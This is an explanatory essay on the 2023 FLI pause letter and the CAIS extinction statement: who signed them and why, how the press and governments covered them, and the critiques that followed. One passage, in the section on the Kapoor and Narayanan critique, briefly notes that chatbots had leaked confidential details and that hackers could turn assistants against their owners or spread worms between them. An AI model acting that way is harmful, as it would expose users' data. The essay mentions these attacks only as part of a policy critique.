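Reported totals for the letter range from about a thousand to 50,000 signatures, partly because people kept signing it. Kahn counted more than 1,100 names on 29 March, and Reuters counted more than 1,800 on 31 March. In September, FLI reported more than 30,000.

The later figures are harder to reconcile. Struckman and Kupiec wrote that the letter had collected over 50,000 signatures in less than two months, far more than the Future of Life Institute (FLI) claimed four months later. FLI's web page for the letter showed 31,810 signatures in August 2026 and 33,705 on another date.

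The most likely explanation is that FLI collected more signatures than it displayed. In the notice that Gorrell copied from the letter's page in the first days, FLI said it was still collecting names but had paused their appearance. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) contain a hint of the backlog. FLI wrote there that over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors had signed. The FAQs carry the date 31 March, when Reuters could count only about 1,800 signatories of every kind. (FLI kept updating the FAQs, so it may have added these numbers later.)

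If so, the 50,000 probably includes submissions that FLI had not yet checked, among them jokes and duplicates, while the totals in the low thirty thousands count only the signatures left after vetting. Struckman and Kupiec do not explain where their figure came from. A later clean-up of the list could explain the small gap between 31,810 and 33,705. "More than 30,000" is the safest description and the one FLI used.

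The letter had about ninety times as many signatures as the statement, which had 350, but that ratio doesn't measure their relative support, because FLI let the public sign while CAIS was recruiting experts and public figures. Neither total shows what share of readers agreed, because nobody recorded how many people read each text and decided not to sign.

### Why the letter's early signatories signed

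Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), studied the letter's signatories for a course in spring 2023. They emailed the first hundred who had public addresses, as well as nearly every early signatory with a connection to MIT, hoping the shared connection would encourage a reply. They asked each person for a half-hour interview, or to fill in one of two online forms if they didn't have time.

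The researchers sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions, a response rate of about 26%, and they spoke to 21 signatories. The respondents lived on five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives. All of them read and approved how the paper presented their views.

Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and quite a few thought a pause was unrealistic or even the wrong step. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, said he didn't believe anybody who signed "would actually expect a six-month pause".

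Most of these conversations took place in late April and early May, when no lab had paused, so hindsight may have shaped what people said they had expected. O'Callahan (2023), however, wrote in *Why I Signed The "Pause" Letter* on 3 April, less than a week after the letter's publication, that he would be delighted by a pause but did not think it would happen. By September, The Guardian (2023) was reporting that Tegmark had not expected the letter to stop the companies either. One participant in the second LessWrong discussion said they might not have signed if they had thought a pause would actually follow.

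A large majority of Struckman and Kupiec's respondents did not share the letter's more apocalyptic fears. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi told them that "doomsday is not upon us" and that people had to deal with "the clear and present danger". His worries included better phishing emails, political polarisation and the loss of white-collar jobs. He "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter, but signed because he saw it as the first public statement in which many technology leaders admitted that AI was too important to leave to the free market.

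Vardi was an extreme case, but others also signed without fully endorsing the letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a researcher at Northeastern University, thought that FLI had made the wrong request for the wrong reasons, but signed because famous names would give the letter public impact. An anonymous signatory had not read all of it. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, described the more usual attitude when he said that nobody agrees with everything in such a document and that "you weigh it up."

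The respondents wanted to reach companies, regulators or the public. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, hoped the letter would give companies "some cover" for being cautious, since a firm that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to reach regulators and said a thousand signatures would change nothing by themselves. Others hoped to make the public pay attention. Joe Kwon, whose research aims to make models behave as expected in new situations, said he would be happy with public attention as a side effect even if the moratorium failed.

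The interviewees' worries were equally varied. Most mentioned job losses, many talked about false information and fraud, and several talked about people growing attached to chatbots or about the power of a few large companies. Winfield was angry that content moderators earn little for looking at traumatic material all day and get no psychological support. A few interviewees feared extinction. James Koppel, a software researcher, argued that nobody should pursue powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity.

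Struckman and Kupiec overstate the gap between these varied signatories and the letter, which they present as being about existential risk. The first two of FLI's four questions are about propaganda and jobs, which many of the interviewees worried about. O'Callahan also saw mixed motives among the letter's supporters. Some feared that AI would destroy humanity, some feared mass unemployment, and others feared scams and warfare. He thought each was a good reason to slow down.

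All the respondents thought AI development was moving too fast, and none would have left it entirely to the free market, but they disagreed about nearly everything else. Perilli did not want OpenAI to stop its work, but asked for the power to inspect training data. Vardi and Phillip Isola of MIT considered, with varying degrees of certainty, treating advanced AI like nuclear and biological weapons. Koppel thought any system more powerful than GPT-4 was unsafe to build.

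The study describes its sample as exceptionally small and acknowledges "unabashed sampling bias". Its sample of signatories excludes people who rejected the letter's caution, as well as those who shared the caution but rejected the pause or the reasoning behind it. Three quarters of those contacted did not contribute, and people with mixed feelings may have been keener to explain themselves than people who simply agreed. The sample also comes from the early signatories, many of whom FLI had approached personally, so it reveals little about the 30,000 who signed later.

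### What is known about the statement's signatories

Nobody seems to have done a similar study of the people who signed the statement. The evidence is individual remarks, mostly from signatories whom journalists chose to quote or who wrote about it themselves. McKibben's reply to Meyer is one example. Bruce Schneier's blog post is more revealing, since he signed the statement without believing that AI could cause human extinction.

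Like Vardi with the letter, Schneier found a reading of the one-sentence statement that he could support and put up with the rest. People who sign a short text may therefore still mean different things by it, and their disagreement may be harder to see because the text gives them less to object to. It is unknown how many other signatories read the sentence as Schneier did. A survey like Struckman and Kupiec's could have asked them how likely they thought extinction was, and whether they would also have signed a version that named propaganda or job losses.

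### When does a longer list lose signatures?

Hendrycks thought that longer texts lose people who object to small details. The letter's list of signatories suggests that a longer text can also attract people by giving them more reasons to sign. A small calculation shows when each effect is larger.

In a hypothetical open letter with five claims, 80% of readers accept each claim, and accepting one doesn't change the odds of accepting another. If readers sign only when they agree with every claim, about 33% will sign (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A letter with only one of the claims would get 80%, so the five-claim letter loses more than half of its possible signatories.

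Now suppose readers sign if they accept at least three of the five claims. About 20% accept exactly three, 41% exactly four and 33% all five, so 94% sign. That is more than would sign a document making any one of the claims alone, because a reader who rejects one or two of the five can still sign.

The result also depends on how popular the claims are, so the right-hand column of the table repeats the calculation for claims that each convince only 40% of readers.

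| Readers sign if they accept | Each claim convinces 80% | Each claim convinces 40% |
|---|---|---|
| The only claim in a one-claim text | 80% | 40% |
| All five claims | 33% | 1% |
| At least four of five | 74% | 9% |
| At least three of five | 94% | 32% |
| At least one of five | Over 99% | 92% |

If each claim convinces 40% of readers, only 32% will accept at least three out of five. For readers who want to agree with most of a list, five claims work better than one only if each claim convinces more than half of readers, and work worse if each convinces fewer than half. A longer list always persuades more of the readers who need only one good reason.

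Real opinions are correlated, which the example ignores. A reader who believes that machines might replace humanity probably also believes that people might lose control of civilisation, so FLI's third and fourth questions are not independent. If the same 80% of readers accepted every claim, all five rows of the left-hand column would show 80%, and the length of the list would make no difference. The true effect of adding a claim, in either direction, is therefore probably smaller than the table suggests.

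The claims in a real letter also carry different weights. Suppose that five dangers attract 94% of readers, as above, and the organisers then add a demand that half of those readers will not sign. The total falls to 47%, well below the 80% for a single danger without a demand. The demand caused the entire drop, but someone comparing the two results might blame the list of dangers, which had increased support. The letter differs from the statement in the same way, because it names several dangers and adds a demand.

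### Who decides in which way?

Most of the academics whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed judged the letter as a whole, as Rosman did. Some were more lenient. Vardi, for example, rejected almost every line but signed for one reason he thought important enough. FLI's longer list probably helped to attract people like these, since it included something for people worried about jobs or the survival of the species. Koppel described the letter as an attempt to "get as many people on board as possible with some common ground".

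The study cannot show how common this attitude was among experts in general, because the two students emailed only people who had signed the letter. This excluded anyone who had refused to sign because they disagreed with a single line.

Some commenters in the LessWrong discussion read the pause letter more strictly. They cared a great deal about AI risk, and FLI might have expected their support, but they examined each recommendation as though they would have to defend it later. The extinction statement, a single sentence with no recommendations, suits such readers much better. Only a handful of them appear in the thread, though, which is too few to show how often professors or company scientists reason the same way.

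The heads of the AI companies probably cared more about the March letter's demand for a pause than about how many claims it made. FLI was asking them to stop their own work, and Altman's complaint was about where the pause should apply, not about the mention of propaganda or jobs. He would have had the same objection if FLI had cut its four questions to one about extinction and kept the pause.

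## How did the press and governments respond?

### Musk in the headlines

Much of the press covered the pause letter on its first day as a story about Elon Musk. On 29 March 2023, his name opened the headlines of The New York Times' *Elon Musk and Others Call for Pause on A.I* (2023), The Guardian's *Elon Musk joins call for pause in creation of giant AI* (2023) and the BBC's *Elon Musk among experts urging a halt to AI training*. Kahn also put Musk first in Fortune, as did a Reuters report carried by the Utah news site KSL, *Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing 'risks to society'*. Time's headline, *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes* (Perrigo, 2023), named nobody else. Fortune, the BBC and KSL also used a photograph of Musk. Some headlines, such as those from SiliconANGLE and Hendrix, were about executives and researchers in general.

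Musk was much less prominent in the articles themselves. The BBC, Fortune, Reuters and Guardian reports do not quote him, nor do the first two versions of the New York Times article. The New York Times and Reuters turned first to Gary Marcus, an academic and entrepreneur who had long complained of flaws in AI systems. The BBC quoted Stuart Russell.

Musk's ties to OpenAI and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave journalists better reasons to mention him than his fame. The BBC noted that he had co-founded OpenAI, whose GPT-4 model the letter used as the upper limit for training during the pause, and that FLI listed him as an external adviser. Reuters, citing the European Union's transparency register, reported that Musk's foundation was FLI's main funder. It repeated this claim in a story on 31 March and later corrected it there.

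The press continued to associate the letter with Musk for months. On 31 March a Reuters headline called it a "Musk-backed campaign". In June *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause* (Mollman, 2023), published in Fortune, referred to the pause "he called for", although FLI had written the letter and Musk was one of many who signed it. In September The Guardian singled out Musk and Wozniak among more than 30,000 signatories.

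### Was the letter covered as a doomsday story?

None of the six headlines about Musk mentions extinction or doomsday. The closest are the two that refer to risks to society.

Most of the articles reported several dangers. The BBC began with "fears of a threat to humanity", then covered misinformation and job losses, citing a Goldman Sachs report that AI could automate millions of jobs. It introduced the letter's question about nonhuman minds with the words "more speculatively". Kahn covered misinformation, jobs and superintelligence in that order. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) listed disinformation and automation before "more catastrophic future risks out of the realms of science fiction".

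An hour after publishing the first version of its article, The New York Times added a long passage on what existing systems could do. Before GPT-4's release, outside testers had coaxed it into suggesting how to buy illegal guns online and into writing Facebook posts to convince women that abortion is unsafe. The newspaper also distinguished between signatories who feared that AI could destroy humanity and others, like Marcus, who worried more about disinformation or about people relying on chatbots for medical and emotional advice. Struckman and Kupiec later found a similar division in their interviews.

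Two reports gave less detail about the letter's concerns. Reuters reduced the dangers to "economic and political disruptions", a phrase from the letter's list of governance measures. The Guardian quoted FLI's line about minds that nobody can reliably control, but none of the letter's four questions.

All six these outlets reported the demand for a pause, though the first two versions of the New York Times article did not give its length. The BBC, Fortune, The New York Times and The Guardian also reported the letter's call for governments to step in if the labs did not pause. Kahn gave the most detail but wrongly wrote that FLI wanted watermarks partly to catch companies that broke the moratorium, a purpose the letter did not give.

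The criticism that the press sensationalized the pause letter as a doomsday warning doesn't fit the first day's coverage well. But people who read only the headlines learned that Musk wanted to pause AI and almost nothing about why. Most of the space in the headlines went to the demand and Musk's name, and they left out the letter's concerns about propaganda and jobs.

### Company chiefs or experts?

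The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) emphasized scientists over company chiefs in presenting its statement. It headed its press release "Top AI Scientists Warn" and named Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio before Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis.

Many journalists reversed the order of the signatories, putting executives before scientists. Roose wrote in The New York Times of "industry leaders" and named the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic before Hinton and Bengio. Insurance Journal, a trade publication, ran Reuters' story as *Top AI CEOs, Experts Raise ‘Risk of Extinction’ From AI* (2023). Meyer's article in Fortune named Altman in the headline, above a photograph of him. The German broadcaster DW used "top AI executives" in its headline, although it told readers that Hinton and Bengio headed the list of signatories. Popular Science called the statement "Big Tech's latest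 AI doomsday warning".

Other outlets kept closer to CAIS's version by using the word "experts" in their headlines, as in the BBC's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn*, MPR News' *Leading experts warn of a risk of extinction from AI* (2023) and the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *AI raises risk of extinction, experts say*. But the BBC mentioned the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind in its first sentence, and its photograph showed a protester outside a London event where Altman had spoken.

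Five of these eight headlines refer to companies or their leaders, so the impression that the story was about company chiefs is only partly right. The executives understandably appealed to journalists. Scientists had been warning about AI for months, but Roose thought it unusual for people to argue that a technology they were racing to build posed grave risks. Reuters described Altman as "the face of AI". Still, the coverage mostly just named him and the other chiefs, as it had Musk in March. None of the four reports by The New York Times, Reuters, Fortune and the BBC contains a new comment about the statement from any of the three chief executives. Roose ended his report with a remark from Altman's Senate testimony two weeks earlier.

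Hendrycks told Reuters that CAIS had invited Musk to sign the May statement and hoped he would do so that week. Reuters also credited Musk and a group of experts with being the first to mention potential risks to society, and dated this to April.

Seven of the eight headlines contain the word "extinction", and the eighth has "doomsday". The CAIS statement gave editors only one danger to report and no proposed action. The headlines fit the view of Max Tegmark of FLI, who signed both documents. He told Reuters that his institute's letter had "mainstreamed pausing" and that the statement was doing the same for extinction.

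### Other harms in the reports on the statement

In the body of the articles, coverage of the statement was at least as broad as coverage of the letter. The table compares how the same four news organisations covered each.

| Report | People in the headline | First person quoted | Dangers mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The letter** | | | |
| The New York Times | Musk "and others" | Gary Marcus | Misinformation, misuse of GPT-4, destruction of humanity |
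| Reuters, in KSL | Musk "and others" | Gary Marcus | Economic and political disruption |
| Kahn, in Fortune | Musk and Wozniak | An Anthropic spokesperson | Misinformation, loss of jobs, superintelligence |
| BBC | Musk and "experts" | Stuart Russell | Misinformation, loss of jobs, replacement of humans, loss of control |
| **The statement** | | | |
| Roose, in The New York Times | "Industry leaders" | Dan Hendrycks | Extinction, misinformation, loss of jobs, biased and incorrect answers |
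| Reuters, in Insurance Journal | "Top AI CEOs, experts" | Dan Hendrycks | Extinction, loss of privacy, misinformation, machines that think for themselves |
| Meyer, in Fortune | Altman | Sam Altman, on the letter | Extinction, propaganda, bias, harm to social bonds |
| BBC | "Experts" | Yann LeCun | Extinction, weapons, misinformation, concentrated power, dependence on AI, bias |

Reuters' coverage was the oddest. Its report on the March letter named hardly any of the several dangers the letter listed, but its report on the May statement, which listed only the risk of extinction, also mentioned privacy and misinformation.

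Journalists supplied some of the additional dangers as background. Critics supplied others, such as the biased automated decisions that Elizabeth Renieris of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI described to the BBC. The rest came from the CAIS website, from which the BBC listed four disaster scenarios, including one in which people become as dependent on machines as the humans in the film *Wall-E*. Hendrycks also told the BBC that work on today's problems could help with many of the later risks.

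The May statement's focus on extinction therefore did not keep other harms out of these reports, but it did change how the reports presented them. In March, the BBC and Fortune reported misinformation as a concern of the letter's signatories. In May, reports often described it as a problem that critics considered more important than extinction.

The CAIS statement was also misreported, even though it was only 22 words long. MPR News opened by saying that experts thought it was "time to impose limits" on AI, which the signatories had not said. DW was more careful, noting that the statement did not explain how severe the risks were, how to reduce them or who should do it.

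Goudarzi (2023) was openly sceptical in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. She asked why people with such grave fears about a technology kept releasing and improving it, and suggested that it might be time to "put the brakes on". This revived the idea of a pause, which CAIS had left out of its statement.

### How the press remembered the letter in May

Several reports on the statement recalled the letter, usually in a narrower form than the press had given it two months earlier.

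In March the BBC reported the letter's concerns about misinformation and lost jobs. In May it quoted only the letter's question about minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The letter's first question was about propaganda, and Meyer's own magazine had reported this on the day the letter came out. Yet Meyer wrote that critics had attacked the letter for drawing attention away from immediate risks "such as the spread of propaganda" and towards long-term ones.

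By the end of May, press coverage of the letter had moved closer to the common impression of it as a doomsday warning. One likely reason is that reporters were comparing it with a statement about extinction, so they picked the part that matched. Critics had also spent two months attacking the letter's more speculative passages. Two articles are limited evidence, but if they are typical, FLI gained less from listing several dangers than the first day's coverage suggests, because journalists later left out the ordinary ones.

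### What larger studies of the coverage found

Researchers have analysed much larger samples of AI news, but none seems to have published separate figures for the letter and the statement. Their results show how common talk of extinction was in general.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) covers news media in 27 countries and sorts the risks they mention into six categories. In North American media, it found societal risks in 50.9% of the coverage, legal and rights-related risks in 32.9%, cognitive risks in 14.1%, content safety risks in 7.6% and existential risks in 6.7%. The shares add up to more than 100%, so the same coverage can count in several categories. The share for existential risks was highest in European and Middle Eastern media, at 9.0%.

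In *Disappointment or hype*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) found that three leading American daily newspapers took a cautious tone and emphasized everyday uses and current impacts more than speculative futures. Another study covers The New York Times, the Dutch De Volkskrant and the Brazilian Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023, which includes the weeks after both documents. According to the University of Manchester's summary of that study, *Less hype, more drama*, journalists were fascinated by systems like ChatGPT but often wrote about tensions and uncertainty over AI's future.

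Studies closer to the events describe more dramatic coverage. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* cites an analysis of British headlines, "What they're not telling you about ChatGPT", which found that many were sensationalised and focused on warnings. That analysis covers the first five months of 2023, so it includes the whole argument over the letter but at most two days of coverage of the statement. It also looks only at headlines, which were the least informative part of the reports on both documents. The findings are compatible because an alarming headline can appear above an article about bias or jobs, and a few weeks of alarm barely show in a sample that covers years.

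*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compares 5,846 articles from before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. It found a large increase in coverage, including in outlets that had paid little attention to AI before, and a larger share of sentences with quotations and comments. The study states that its method cannot establish what caused these changes. The BBC remarked that coverage of the "existential" threat had "snowballed" since the letter, but this doesn't show that the letter was the cause, because ChatGPT had already made AI a major news subject and Hinton left Google between the letter and the statement.

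### Official replies to the letter

Some politicians answered the letter directly. The Conversation reports that François-Philippe Champagne, Canada's innovation minister, responded on Twitter, and that the government's replies stressed the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill that predated the letter. In April, a dozen members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI Act responded with their own open letter. They shared FLI's sense of urgency and asked for a world summit on AI, but did not endorse the pause.

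Other events only happened at about the same time. Britain published its policy paper on AI regulation on 29 March, the same day as the letter, so it can hardly have been a reply. The two texts did conflict, since FLI wanted new regulators dedicated to AI, while the British government had ruled one out and proposed to coordinate existing regulators without giving them new powers. The Guardian's first subheading contrasted the signatories' alarm with a government that "shuns regulation", but the newspaper dropped the contrast about four hours later. It also printed comments from Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, and Lucy Powell of the opposition Labour Party, but these were about the policy paper.

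Europol, the EU's police agency, had warned of phishing, disinformation and cybercrime two days before the letter appeared. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT soon afterwards over privacy concerns, which FLI had not mentioned in the letter.

### Official replies to the statement

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, responded to the statement almost at once, when reporters asked him about it. He began with AI's benefits, such as new antibiotics and helping paralysed people walk. He then acknowledged that people would worry about reports of "existential risks, like pandemics or nuclear wars", and said he wanted them "to be reassured" that the government was looking at the matter very carefully. The comparison came from the CAIS statement, though Sunak used the broader term "existential risks" instead of "extinction".

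His answer is good evidence that the statement led a head of government to discuss the subject in public, but not that it changed his policy, because the measures the BBC reported him citing were already under way. He had met the heads of major AI companies the week before and had raised the issue at a summit of the G7, a group of rich democracies.

Governments had also begun to mention extinction before CAIS published its statement. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, a critical reply to the statement, notes that the British prime minister's office had raised the risk and that a White House strategy document had mentioned it. The March letter may have contributed, but it does not contain the word "extinction", and company chiefs had been talking to both governments in the meantime.

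The extinction statement came out on the day American and European officials were meeting in Sweden for a council on trade and technology, where they expected to discuss AI regulation. DW reported that the statement was published "to coincide" with the meeting, which implies a plan, but Reuters wrote only that the two coincided. Altman was also due to meet Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, that Thursday. In June he was due to meet Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner, to discuss how OpenAI would comply with the AI Act, which the EU had been working on long before the statement.

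The clearest link between either document and an official speech is von der Leyen's State of the Union address to the European Parliament in September 2023, in which she quoted CAIS's sentence. *Big bang, low bar* (Price 2024), an article on how public debate handles unlikely disasters, cites the address and discussions at the White House and Downing Street among the signs that existential risk had reached "some surprising tables". Price does not trace the discussions in Washington and London to the statement. The US executive order on AI and the British safety summit came later, but the timing alone does not show that CAIS influenced them.

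The statement was easy for politicians to use. Von der Leyen could read out the whole text in a few seconds and cite the experts behind it without committing the Commission to any particular measure. Politicians quoting FLI's letter had to choose a passage, and endorsing the whole letter meant defending the pause.

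## What was the pause letter criticised for?

Several of the best-known researchers who study AI's effects on information and work attacked the letter within days, even though the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had begun its list of dangers with propaganda and jobs. They thought FLI had picked the wrong version of each harm and had exaggerated what AI could do, which they saw as free advertising for the companies. Other critics, many from the technology industry, said little about the list of dangers and objected to the pause. Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* (2023) noted that the letter had divided AI's critics from one another as well as from AI's enthusiasts.

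### Three pairs of harms

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, wrote the most systematic critique, *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published in AI Snake Oil. They agreed with FLI that misinformation, safety and effects on labour were three of AI's main risks, but argued that FLI had chosen a speculative version of each and ignored the version already hurting people.

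| Concern in the letter | The version they called speculative | The version they called real |
|---|---|---|
| Propaganda and untruth | Malicious groups automate disinformation | People rely on AI output that is wrong |
| Automation of all jobs | AI makes every job obsolete | Companies exploit labour and gain power over workers |
| Replacement of humans and loss of control | Long-term existential risk | Security flaws in existing chatbots and assistants |

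Kapoor and Narayanan argued that the hard part of spreading disinformation is getting people to see it, not writing it. Free language models capable of writing it had been available for some time, and nobody had made prominent use of them for propaganda. The two worried more about automation bias, people's tendency to trust automated systems too much. Language models produce plausible sentences that may be false. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles and later found errors in 41.

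On jobs, Kapoor and Narayanan objected that FLI had taken OpenAI's own report on GPT-4 at face value. They called this "criti-hype", meaning criticism that repeats the seller's boasts. The excitement around GPT-4 came largely from its results in tests such as the US bar exam. An exam designed for people reveals little about how useful a program is at work. Meanwhile, companies had trained image generators on artists' work without paying or crediting the artists, and workers who filtered toxic material for ChatGPT had earned less than $2 an hour. Kapoor and Narayanan proposed taxing AI companies to fund the arts.

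Their third pair contrasts existential risk with ordinary computer security. Users had already extracted confidential details from nearly every chatbot on the market. Hackers might make an AI assistant reveal its owner's personal data or shut down other systems, or might release a worm that spreads between assistants. None of this required a model more capable than GPT-4.

A pause on training would therefore have done nothing about the harms in the right-hand column. Kapoor and Narayanan thought the letter might make things worse, because fear of misuse gives companies an excuse to keep their models secret, which makes it harder for outside researchers to find security flaws. OpenAI had already given disinformation as one reason for revealing so little about GPT-4.

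The pairs simplify the letter. FLI's first question covers "untruth" as well as propaganda, which would include CNET's faulty articles. Liability for harm, one of FLI's seven governance measures, could help someone a chatbot had misdiagnosed. The criticism is stronger on labour, because the letter contains nothing about artists or the people who filter toxic content.

In its FAQs, the Future of Life Institute answered the charge of hype by saying that no law of nature prevented AI from matching people at almost any task, though it admitted it might be wrong. It also argued that AI could be dangerous without reaching that level, and cited researchers who had shown in 2022 that a drug-design model could propose new biochemical weapons. This example is a good answer to the charge of hype but a poor argument for the pause, since the drug model was far from being a successor to GPT-4.

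FLI answered the charge that it ignored present harms by pointing to the regulations it had supported. That support is good evidence that FLI cared about these harms, but it doesn't show how a halt on larger models would have reduced them.

### The "Stochastic Parrots" authors

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", the first work listed in FLI's notes. The title refers to programs that string likely words together without understanding them. The four answered the letter in a joint statement on 31 March. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with several of FLI's recommendations and had proposed some themselves in 2021, such as ways to tell real media from synthetic. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations.

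The four mainly objected that the letter blamed machines rather than companies. They argued that phrases like FLI's "powerful digital minds" make people imagine a sentient being behind the text. They wanted attention on the companies, which in their view exploit people, centralise power and increase inequality. Adding bias and low pay to the letter's list of concerns would not have satisfied them if it still mainly blamed machines.

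Gebru also objected to the citation itself. According to NDTV, she wrote on Twitter that FLI had said "the opposite of what we say", because her paper warns against inflated claims about AI. Max Tegmark defended the citation on the grounds that a citation only claims support for one sentence. This answers only half of her complaint, because that sentence also describes AI as having "human-competitive intelligence", a description Gebru and her co-authors reject.

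Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have". Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a misinformation researcher whose work FLI had also cited, found it "pretty rich" that Elon Musk had signed a warning about propaganda, since civil society groups had reported more misinformation on Twitter after he bought it. Twitter was also about to charge researchers for its data, and she said its restrictions had already affected her laboratory.

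Some critics objected to FLI's philosophy. Meyer (2023), in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call*, reported that Bender and the German technology critic Jürgen Geuter distrusted the letter partly because FLI espouses longtermism, an ethical view that gives great weight to humanity's survival in the very distant future. In Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, the philosopher and historian Émile Torres argued that longtermists had promoted advanced AI as humanity's saviour, that billionaires and companies had then started building it, and that the same people were now alarmed at the speed. This may explain why critics distrusted FLI, but it does not refute the letter, because someone who cares only about people alive today could ask all four of its questions.

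### Was the pause a sensible demand?

Mitchell also told Reuters that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". FLI later suggested a limit on training computation but did not give a number.

Spinellis argued in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* that a ceiling at the level of GPT-4, which people thought was the most powerful model in existence, would have stopped OpenAI while its competitors caught up. Defining that level precisely would not have solved this problem. He suggested a much lower ceiling, which would have bound more companies. FLI wrote in its FAQs that it was only concerned with the largest projects. This doesn't answer Spinellis, who was asking why the others should be exempt.

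Spinellis also wanted a longer pause, because democracies need more than six months to pass the laws FLI wanted, as FLI itself conceded. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, asked why FLI had chosen six months rather than six weeks or six years. Aaronson was working on AI safety theory at OpenAI that year but wrote for himself. A colleague who had signed the letter told him that academics had only just begun writing papers on ChatGPT's safety when GPT-4 made the work obsolete. Aaronson joked that six months was just long enough to get papers into conferences. The colleague had a point, because outside researchers can't check systems that companies replace every few months.

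Aaronson asked the signatories how anyone would know that it was safe to resume, and FLI offered no test in its FAQs. He also asked whether the same reasoning would have stopped the printing press, radio or the internet, which terrible people have also misused. He thought that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had refused to sign because six months was too short, could at least answer consistently. Yudkowsky believed that AI could become to humans what humans are to orangutans, which no earlier technology could.

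Societies normally deal with propaganda and lost jobs through laws, courts and welfare, without halting the technologies that contribute to them, such as the printing press. The first two questions in FLI's letter, about propaganda and jobs, are therefore weak reasons for an emergency stop. Many of the people who worried about these problems did not share the fears behind the letter's other two questions.

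Industry critics, including Andrew Ng, focused on whether anyone could enforce a pause. Tim Hwang, chief executive of the data company FiscalNote, told Meyer that FLI had valid concerns but that it was impractical "to tell an entire industry to stop making money". Arati Prabhakar, the White House's science policy director, heard a lot of talk about pulling the plug but told Axios she was "not sure there is a single plug". By April, Bill Gates and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt had also opposed the pause, according to ETCentric's *Mixed Reactions to ‘Pause’ on AI Models Larger than GPT-4* (2023).

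FLI had hoped that a joint promise would free the companies from the pressure to compete, but six months later Tegmark told The Guardian that the companies were locked in a "race to the bottom". FLI's best precedent was the pause in recombinant DNA research, which scientists imposed on their own work. That is weak evidence about what would happen if governments imposed a pause on unwilling companies.

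Other critics feared that a pause would help China. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, warned of this on the day the letter came out. ITIF's *Elon Musk and Over 1,100 Others Say AI Race Is ‘Dangerous’* (2023) described the center as an industry group backed by Cisco, eBay and Google, so its sponsors had an interest in whether a pause happened. Daniel Petre, an Australian technology investor with no apparent connection to the group, made the same argument, asking whether the Chinese or the Russians would stop if the big American companies magically did.

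FLI replied in its FAQs that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, and that nobody "wins" by developing systems they might not be able to control. Petre imagined American companies stopping alone, while FLI had asked for a pause that included all key actors. However, FLI never explained how it would get Chinese laboratories to join.

The claim that six months was too short is less convincing now. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in *AI as Normal Technology* in May 2026 that adversaries, especially states, can match the most advanced AI within months. A country with a lead of only a few months could lose most of it by pausing alone for six. Kapoor and Narayanan see the speed of imitation as a reason to stop relying on restrictions at all, and would rather make society better at withstanding misuse. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but AI has no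 such physical bottleneck and its main techniques are widely known.

### Musk's money and motives

Musk signed the letter, advised FLI and had given it money, so some critics suspected him of trying to slow OpenAI down while he built a competitor. The timing looks suspicious. He founded a company called X.AI on 9 March 2023, about three weeks before the letter appeared, according to eNCA's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company*. Fortune (2023), citing the Financial Times, reported that he had also bought thousands of Nvidia processors for the project. Tegmark told Reuters that the suspicion was "quite hilarious" and that Musk had no part in drafting the letter.

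The FAQs contain nothing about Musk's donations. Fortune (2022) reported that the Musk Foundation gave FLI $4 million in 2021, and PC Gamer called the foundation FLI's largest listed donor. But InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups, reports that Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin gave FLI $665.8 million in cryptocurrency that same year, about 160 times as much. The European Union's transparency register, which Reuters relied on, seems to have left him out.

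On its finances page, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) calls Buterin "our largest donor by far" and says that none of its donors has a role in its decisions except Jaan Tallinn, who sits on its board. It also says that it takes no money from large technology companies. These are FLI's own assurances, but they are believable because Buterin's gift was large enough that FLI did not need to please Musk.

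Musk may still have signed for selfish reasons. As Spinellis pointed out, a ceiling at GPT-4 would have suited any company that was behind OpenAI, and X.AI had barely started. But Musk could have had that motive even if he had never funded FLI. The connection to Musk also doesn't clearly distinguish the letter from the statement, since by July his company, now called xAI, had Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety as an adviser.

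### Disinformation since 2023

For about two years Kapoor and Narayanan seemed to be right about disinformation. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, concluded that AI had mattered less in the 2024 presidential election than people had feared. Herbert Chang, a social scientist at Dartmouth College, told PolitiFact that traditional formats still worked better and that accounts with large followings used AI less. A study he co-wrote found that AI-generated images were less likely to go viral.

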